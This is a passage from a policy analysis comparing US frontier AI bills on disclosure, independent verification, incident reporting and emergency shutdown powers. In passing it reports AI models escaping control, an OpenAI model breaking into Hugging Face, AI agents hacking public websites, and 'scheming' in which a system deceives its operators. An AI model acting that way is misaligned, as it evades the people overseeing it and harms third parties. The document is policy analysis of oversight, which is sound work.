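A large developer would have one year from enactment, or 90 days after reaching that tier if that is later, to publish a frontier AI framework covering all its frontier models. As in Illinois, the company would have to follow the framework, review it every year and explain major changes. The required contents are similar too, including danger thresholds and the security of unreleased model weights. The company would also have to explain how it:

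- uses its test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
- brings in outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- follows widely accepted practices and makes sure that its own staff carry the framework out.

The item on weights does not set a required level of security. A company could satisfy it by describing defenses that would stop an ordinary criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. The Under Secretary could set a higher standard, since the bill orders minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office treats those requirements as binding on companies. However, the section that requires companies to publish a framework does not mention them, and its penalties apply only to violations of that section. A company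 might argue in court that it had complied by covering every subject on the list.

The draft's list also covered how a developer manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The sponsors dropped that item but added a requirement that developers send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of those risks, normally every three months. The government would therefore learn more than under the draft, but the public might learn less.

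Every frontier developer, including Alder, would have to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report resembles the Illinois report, except that developers of every size would have to include their risk assessments and the results. It does not cover training data, which H.R. 8094 puts first. The bill sets no start date for these reports, so the requirement would presumably begin as soon as the bill became law.

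For the lowest tier, the report could contain very little. It must describe risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but Alder would not need a framework and so might have no assessments to describe. A company that only uses a model internally would not have to report on it. A developer releasing a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons could send its report to the Under Secretary first and publish it later. Knowingly false statements in a report would be illegal, with an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

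The bill's incident reporting rules are considerably stronger than Illinois's, with the same deadlines but more reportable events. Frontier developers would have to tell the Under Secretary about unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and the kind of deception that also counts in Illinois. Stolen weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore probably have been reportable as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that term. The draft also counted any failure of a model's safeguards as an incident, which might have flooded the government with reports of users tricking chatbots.

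Houchin's bill would keep most details of reported incidents private, although she said when it came out that the OpenAI escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Only officials who need to know and state attorneys general who opt in could read the reports. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary without names, starting by January 2028.

Companies could black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which the draft did not require. But the new bill, unlike the draft, would also let companies redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms." There is good reason to hide some of these, such as the exact rules of a filter that blocks questions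 about weapons. But a safety framework consists largely of such mechanisms, so a company that used the exception freely could publish a framework with little left in it.

### Auditors and verifiers

Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would each have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The requirement closely resembles the Illinois audit, including its rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a license.

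Dogwood would also need an IVO, whose task is harder than an auditor's. The IVO has to decide whether Dogwood's framework, its management of that framework and its actual safeguards are adequate, including for models that Dogwood uses only internally. King compares an audit to checking that a student has written the assigned essay, and the IVO's assessment to judging the essay's argument.

To get a license, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Dogwood would then choose a licensed IVO and give it access to records, staff and systems. Dogwood could set reasonable security rules, and the IVO would have to disclose any important limits on what it saw.

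In a normal assessment, the IVO would send its report to Dogwood and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Dogwood could not ask for changes before the government saw it. Within 14 days, Dogwood would tell the IVO in writing what it had done or planned to do about any weaknesses. The IVO would have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. By day 30, Dogwood would have to send the Under Secretary a further report that included the opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

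Assessments would take place at least every six months, and more often if the IVO thought the risks called for it. If the IVO later learned something that overturned a favorable finding, it would have seven days to report that. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

Supporters like this design because Congress would not have to choose the tests. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and promotes it to policymakers, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. King expects the market to attract engineers from AI companies and people from the insurance industry. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

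An IVO has a conflict of interest because its customer is the company it verifies. King argues that no developer wants an IVO known for being slow or incompetent. That is plausible, but a developer might also prefer one known for being lenient, and competition would then push standards down. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

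The bill tries to counter this. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have had inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the company ignored. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry.

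Lawsuits would do little to hold IVOs accountable. Someone who lost a relative or a business in an AI catastrophe generally could not sue the IVO that had approved the model, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be found guilty of it. Without this shield, few organizations might enter the market, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But almost the only check on IVOs would then be the threat of losing their licenses, and the official who could revoke a license would be a political appointee whom the Commerce Secretary chooses without a Senate vote.

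The start date is also unclear. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients. That deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment at the earliest, assuming the rules came out on time and the first license followed the same day. If no suitable organization applied, the requirement would never take effect.

### How much catastrophic risk is acceptable?

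Every IVO would apply the same standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In effect, an IVO would multiply the size of each possible catastrophe by its probability, add up the results, and compare the total with the expected benefits.

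Suppose Dogwood's new model would bring $20 billion of benefits in a year and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. It still passes at a one in 100 chance, when the expected loss is $10 billion, and fails only when the chance reaches about one in 50. Most people would probably not call a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster acceptable, but the bill's definition would allow it on these figures, and it allows more danger the more useful a model is.

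The definition also compares totals and does not account for cheap improvements. A $10 million safeguard that halved the one in 1,000 risk would save $500 million in expected losses, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would overwhelmingly favor it. But Dogwood's model already passes without the safeguard, so an IVO applying the definition literally would have no grounds to call its absence a deficiency.

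The same test becomes extremely strict under different assumptions. If an IVO believes that the model has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction, that amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. At roughly $13 million per life, close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss is over $100 billion, and the model fails by a wide margin. Dogwood would object that such a remote possibility is not a "foreseeable and material" risk, which the bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires. The bill does not settle this, and nobody can reliably measure such probabilities, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

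The bill also does not specify whose benefits count. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but the patient who takes the drug usually gets both. With a frontier model, much of the benefit could go to the developer and its customers, while people who have never used it bear the risk of a pandemic or a failed power grid. Under the definition, an IVO could count Dogwood's profits as a benefit.

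The standard still has some merit. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model, including those that help to find medicines or fix security holes. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard and holding both developers and verifiers to it. The Under Secretary's rules for assessments could also fix many of the standard's weaknesses, for example by requiring IVOs to examine worst cases and to report any cheap safeguard a company had refused. But the bill does not require the rules to do either.

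### Fines, and the power to stop a model

A developer that broke the disclosure rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A missing framework could cost up to $365 million in a year, compared with roughly $19 million for a similar omission under H.R. 8094. A large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day. The US attorney general could sue, as could a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold.

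These fines apply when a company fails to publish, report, cooperate or follow its own framework. If Dogwood met those requirements but its IVO still found its safeguards inadequate, Dogwood would have to respond in writing, and the public would see a redacted version of the finding. But the bill contains no fine for leaving the weakness unfixed and no ban on releasing the model anyway. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might provide some authority to act, but the phrase appears in a list about licensing IVOs and may refer only to them.

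The government could intervene directly only if the Commerce Secretary found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but would never be required to. This power would apply to all three tiers. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, but only very large developers would have IVOs. For Alder, Birch or Cedar, the warning would have to come from an incident report, the developer itself or the government's own work.

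Suppose the Secretary acts against Dogwood. The steps would be:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving Dogwood notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the order can come first.
2. Dogwood has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings.
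4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

If Dogwood asked for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. Dogwood could not ask a court to block the provisional order unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could later set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

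An order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Dogwood could not avoid it by renaming the model. The order would do little about weights that other people had already downloaded.

The emergency section would also limit the government. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need a written order, and the company could get a hearing. No such procedure existed when administration officials made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models in 2026. Officials who gave another reason, such as espionage, could still use any other powers they had. Developers may well value these limits more than they fear the emergency power.

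### What supporters and critics want changed

The new bill won over some of the draft's critics. A safety group had complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written," but King quotes him describing the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." King also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, calling it "meaningfully better." Part of this shift concerns the bill's narrower override of state laws rather than its audits and emergency orders.

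The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described the bill as the strongest federal proposal so far but unlikely to fully satisfy either safety advocates or the companies. Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "not perfect" and only a first step.

Fathom, which supports the bill, made the most important criticism of its design. It asked for powers to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." As written, the bill would give the government plenty of information about a company with weak safeguards and let it suspend the company's model in an emergency, but would give it very few powers short of that. A regulator that could act only at the last moment might act too late, or hesitate to shut down a product with millions of users.

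Trahan has since moved toward the critics' position. On November 19, she outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would expand independent verification, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The revisions would also keep stronger state laws in force and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. If verification expanded far enough, a company like Cedar might need an IVO after all. Trahan proposed the revisions separately from Obernolte and had not released the full text as of November 25.

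## What did earlier and rival bills propose?

The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 8094 rely mainly on what companies publish. Rival bills would have companies give the government something directly, such as a confidential report, early access to a model, or control over whether the model keeps running. Most of these bills have made little progress, but one from 2023 got through a Senate committee, which H.R. 8094 has not done.

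### Thune and Klobuchar: reports on risky uses

In November 2023, Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312). The printed bill lists four sponsors from each party. Holly Fechner, a lawyer at Covington, and her colleagues wrote that it appeared to be one of the first bills with actual text for regulating AI testing and use across industries.

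The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill in 2024. That version, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), ignores computing power and sorts AI systems by what people use them for. At the bottom, online platforms would only have to tell users that they use generative AI. The two upper tiers carry the real duties:

- A high-impact system decides whether a person gets housing, a job, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance.
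- A critical-impact system helps with decisions about collecting people's biometric data without their consent, running infrastructure such as power grids, or criminal justice.

In both tiers, the use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate people's legal rights. In the 2023 text, a risk had to be severe, intense, probable and long-lasting to count as "significant". The 2024 text requires only one such quality, for example severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm.

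A landlord's simple screening software could therefore be high-impact, while a frontier model able to hack banks would fall outside both tiers until someone used it for a listed purpose. The high-impact tier also covers only systems that make a decision or "substantially replace" human judgment, so an employer could argue that its applicant-ranking software is exempt because a manager still makes the choice.

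Under the bill, a bank that wanted to use an AI system to decide on loans would first have to send the Commerce Department a "transparency report," which the bill did not require anyone to publish. The report would describe the bank's policies on AI risk, the system's purposes, its expected costs and benefits, and how the bank measured risks and planned to respond to problems. The bank would file again every year, and whenever it changed the system's purpose or the type of data the system used. It could leave out trade secrets and confidential business information.

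The developer that supplied the system would report to the bank instead of the government. It would have to give the bank an overview of the training data, including any copyrighted or personal material, along with the model's size and design, its known limitations and a list of prohibited uses. The bill's civil penalties would apply only to companies that deploy AI systems, so a developer that withheld this information would face no obvious fine.

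A company deploying a critical-impact system would have to assess its risks at least 30 days before launch and send Commerce an outline of the assessment within 90 days of finishing it, so the outline could arrive as late as 60 days after launch. Commerce could not block a system based on the outline. It would write testing standards, but companies would certify their own compliance. Fines could reach the greater of $300,000 or twice the product's value, and Commerce could ban a company from deploying such systems only for an intentional violation.

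The sponsors intended the bill to regulate lightly. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, called it "a light-touch framework" in the announcement from the Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján, *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023).

The committee approved the rewritten bill on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The committee's chair, Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell, did not formally report it to the full Senate until December 18, when 16 days of that Congress remained. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it expired.

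Thune became majority leader the next month. In September 2026, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed a "revived AI safety bill" from him, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz among the proposals lawmakers were working on. By then, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

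### Hawley and Blumenthal: from licenses to tests

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first proposed much stricter rules. Their one-page framework of September 2023, an outline without legislative text, called for an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

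Two years later, the senators replaced the license with a testing program in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill covers developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program and would test the models in classified conditions, with expert teams trying to defeat the models' safeguards. The department runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, so its staff can check models for dangerous knowledge that companies may not legally possess.

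Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed for the work. That could include a model's code, weights and training data, which none of the publication bills would require. Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), describes developers submitting information before they deploy a model, but the bill's text would require them to supply these materials only "on request."

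A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The ban applies only to developers that don't cooperate, so a developer that handed over everything the department asked for could release a model that failed every test. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, however, so an Energy Secretary who considered a developer's participation incomplete until the testing ended could hold up a release for months.

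The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." Some of the listed incidents are familiar, such as loss of control, threats to infrastructure, and "scheming," in which a system deceives the people who run it. Others are hard to test for, such as a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The definition of loss of control covers everyday chatbot failures, because it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction."

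The developer would get a formal report on its own model, but the public would get nothing under the bill. Congress would get a yearly plan for permanent oversight based on the results. Licensing remains only as a topic for the department's recommendations in that plan. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

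The bill does not specify how the Energy Department should protect the weights it collects. A single government store of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and even a developer with excellent security would have to rely on the department to keep its model safe.

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to put S. 2938 to a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to the bill's text and quotes their letter, in which they cited AI agents hacking into public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." By then, the testing idea had also spread to a much larger draft AI bill from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The draft's table of contents lists a program with the same name and an obligation to participate.

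At the end of that month, Hawley outlined another bill, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. It would make companies liable for harm from AI agents they design recklessly, and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Liability lawsuits can also reveal information, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, but usually only after someone has suffered harm.

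### Moran: reporting dangers in confidence

On June 25, 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days after discovering a danger to report it to the Commerce Secretary. Commerce would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees. The FRONTIER Act would set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but give Congress only a yearly summary.

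Moran's bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents. If a developer found in testing that its model could design a pathogen, it would have to report that even if no breach or incident had occurred. The list of critical safety incidents in *The Frontier Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, does not include an equivalent category.

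The bill leaves Commerce to decide, in consultation with AI developers and other experts, which models it covers and how serious a danger must be to trigger a report. As with other reporting laws, a company can report only what it finds, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly will have more to report than a careless competitor and may look more dangerous. A separate duty to test would reduce that problem.

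### Warner and Cantwell: testing before release

Two bills from Senate Democrats would let the government examine models before the public can use them. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, in July 2026. Developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights and technical details needed to run them at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also create an AI risk board at NIST and a public registry of models.

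Incident reporting would remain voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). So the NSA would receive a copy of the model but might never learn that an earlier version had escaped from a test.

With the weights, the NSA could run a model on its own classified computers, retrain it to remove its safeguards and see what it could do without them, which testers who can only send questions to a company's service usually cannot do. But the NSA also hacks foreign networks, and a developer might suspect that the agency would rather use a model's hacking skills than warn anyone about them. The fine for refusing is at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938.

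The second bill would create an AI Safety Board and give the federal government access to models 45 days before release, more than twice the lead time in S. 5061. Warner led the bill, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who wrote the AI Systems Transparency Act with Britt, co-sponsored it. In an interview with Grube (2026), *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, Schatz argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. According to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, a Republican objection blocked the bill in the Senate, and Warner promised to keep pushing it.

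Cantwell, the chair who reported the Thune–Klobuchar bill in 2024, published a six-part plan on October 7, 2026 that is not yet a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write safety standards for systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met them before it released a model. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. Developers would have to give these testers the access they needed, disclose serious risks and report incidents such as loss of control over an autonomous agent.

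In 2024, Cantwell's committee approved a bill under which companies would certify themselves. Her new plan would not let them do so, although MeriTalk's summary does not explain what would happen to a model that failed its audit. The plan also calls for human oversight of AI in hiring, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge the results. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again in January 2027, so her outline may matter more than several of the finished bills.

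### Lieu and Sanders: the power to stop a model

On July 23, 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act came out, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to shut down or limit a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company without a working switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order could owe up to $20 million, double the FRONTIER Act's maximum for defying an emergency order.

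The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Safety groups praised the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that escapes human control.

The action against Anthropic the month before shows why a purpose-built power might be useful. The Commerce Department had placed export controls on two of the company's models after Amazon researchers found a way past one model's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. Officials had used a trade rule because it was available, and it affected far more people than they intended.

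Moran sponsored both this bill and the reporting bill, which complement each other. The reports would go to Commerce, but DHS would give the orders. If Congress passed both bills as their sponsors described them, Commerce would have to relay a warning to DHS before DHS could act on it.

The most far-reaching proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most powerful AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department's jobs unfilled.

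After that, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and the government's approval for each release. They would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Violators of the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize and destroy a company's technology. The charter resembles the license Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, but the penalties are much harsher.

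The Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence matters because prison is at stake. A system qualifies if it either exceeds human performance across most tasks or is capable of planning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models can already write such a plan, if a poor one. S. 2938 defines the term only for research purposes, and requires that a system work autonomously for long stretches, match humans at most tasks, and be able to change itself in ways that could evade human control. The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban models that try to deceive people, and "AI building AI."

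Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. As the new Congress prepares its own legislation, Crowell & Moring lists kill switches and a superintelligence ban among the ideas with some bipartisan support.

### What each design would reveal

The table groups the proposals by what the government would receive.

| What the government would receive | Proposal | Sponsors | Status on December 5, 2026 |
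|---|---|---|---|
| Published information, plus some confidential material | H.R. 8094; FRONTIER Act | Both parties | Pending |
| Confidential reports | Thune–Klobuchar bill (2023) | Four Republicans, four Democrats | Approved in committee in 2024, expired January 2025 |
| Confidential reports | AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Pending |
| Code, weights and data on request | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Pending |
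| Weights 21 days before release | Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (D) | Pending |
| Access 45 days before release | AI Safety Board bill | Democrats, led by Warner | Blocked by a Republican objection |
| Access for testers, incident reports, audits before release | Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | Outline only |
| Power to order a shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Pending |
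| Power to refuse a license | 2023 licensing framework | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Outline only |
| Full access, and power to refuse a charter or a release | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Pending |

The break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case for several of these bills because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Under Moran's reporting bill, OpenAI would probably have had seven days to tell Commerce, if the department's rules covered the model. Under the Secure A.I. Development Act, the NSA might have received nothing by then, since the deadline depends on the release date. The Energy Department could have asked for the model under S. 2938 at any time after training began, but only if it knew the model existed. DHS could have ordered a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act once it learned of the break-in.

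Publication is the only design that informs people outside the government, because the others keep disclosures confidential. A hospital choosing between two models can compare what their developers say about medical errors, and a researcher can test a published claim and show that it is false. But companies know that customers, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers will read what they publish, so they have a strong reason to keep it vague.

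A confidential report can include details that shouldn't be published, such as the exact steps a model took to get around its controls. It can also describe a near miss that would embarrass the company, or a model the public doesn't know about. Officials who receive reports from several developers might notice a recurring failure that no single company could see.

Government testers with access to a model can find things the developer doesn't know, because they can use classified information and methods the company has never seen. They also don't have to take the company's word for the results. But a model's weights reveal little about the company itself, such as whether its managers ignored a warning or how many employees could have copied the files. Officials would need reports to learn that, or the access to staff and facilities that the Sanders–Casar bill proposes.

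A power to stop a model provides the least information by itself, though a kill-switch rule could show whether a company can shut its model down if the regulator required a demonstration. Licenses and charters provide more because companies must answer questions to get them. Under a reporting law, the model stays on the market while officials notice that something is missing and prove it, whereas a company seeking a license must wait until its answers are complete. Licensing would also delay careful companies if the agency had too few experts to read the applications.

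## Would the disclosures tell the public and regulators enough?

A disclosure law only requires developers to disclose information, so it does little good if they disclose little or nobody can act on it. By December 2026 there was some evidence on both points. Researchers had scored what companies publish, and California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

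### The case for starting with disclosure

Outsiders can check a company's conduct against the promises it publishes. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The group thought the framework required protections against a model defying its developer once the model's hacking ability was high, while OpenAI thought it required them only if the model could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute had no public resolution, but outsiders could raise it only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model.

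Disclosure is also cheap for companies that already test their models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that developers whose system cards already contain the information SB 53 requires would count as complying. They mostly pay for extra staff time and legal review, whereas a company waiting for a license could lose weeks of sales.

Finally, a government can enforce disclosure before anyone agrees on how safe a model has to be. An official can check whether a company published a required document without knowing how to measure the risk of a cyberattack. ConductAtlas, a policy tracker, describes H.R. 8094 as regulating what developers must say about their systems but not what the systems may do.

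Public commitments sometimes change what a company does. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. OpenAI had chosen both the threshold and the response. Another company could set a higher threshold, or none that its models were likely to reach.

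### How much companies publish

Critics of disclosure laws point to the freedom they leave companies. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, a company picks its own danger thresholds and can redact what it publishes. It can also comply by accurately describing a risk it has done little to reduce. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance and institutions able to check it.

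The broadest measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the sources of its training data. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies scored an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

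The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators, made several old ones harder to meet and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. IBM's lead over the rest is better evidence, because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM doesn't compete at the frontier, so it has fewer secrets to protect. The team published these scores before SB 53 took effect, so they reflect what companies disclosed when few laws required it.

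Safety frameworks fare no better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and one combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored only about 52%. The study also noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework under SB 53, which was the point at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

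Requiring disclosure by law does not guarantee detail either. A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about their training data since January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted disclosures. OpenAI's was short and general, stating for example that the company also uses synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. An actor could not learn from either document whether a model had been trained on her films. Companies would probably offer something similar under H.R. 8094 unless the FTC's rules were stricter.

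### Promises that change quietly

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether readers of such justifications would learn which commitments had changed. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

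Companies had published some explanation for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader of the explanation would not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Even if mentioning only the type of commitment counts as disclosure, 30% of the changes went undisclosed.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a promise, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. Companies' explanations of the changes failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An auditor could have tested the old wording against a number, but now has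 to ask DeepMind what "substantially" means.

These percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the changes independently. Other AI coders often disagreed with Zhu about whether an explanation covered a change fully or only partly, though they found much the same pattern of weakening.

The study found no improvement after SB 53 took effect. Explanations omitted 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before 2026, and 67% in five completed later. Eight revisions are too few to attribute the rise to the law. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. One of them, which produced a new version in June 2026, made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, which does not define a "material modification",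 but a regulator could reasonably ask the company why it published no justification.

The FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness because it also requires only a justification. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction, which a marked-up copy of the old text would satisfy. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but not for the largest one. Its explanation of that revision did not identify 58 of the 86 changes. Congress could adopt the proposal by adding a sentence to the bill, at almost no cost to developers.

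### Enforcement in California

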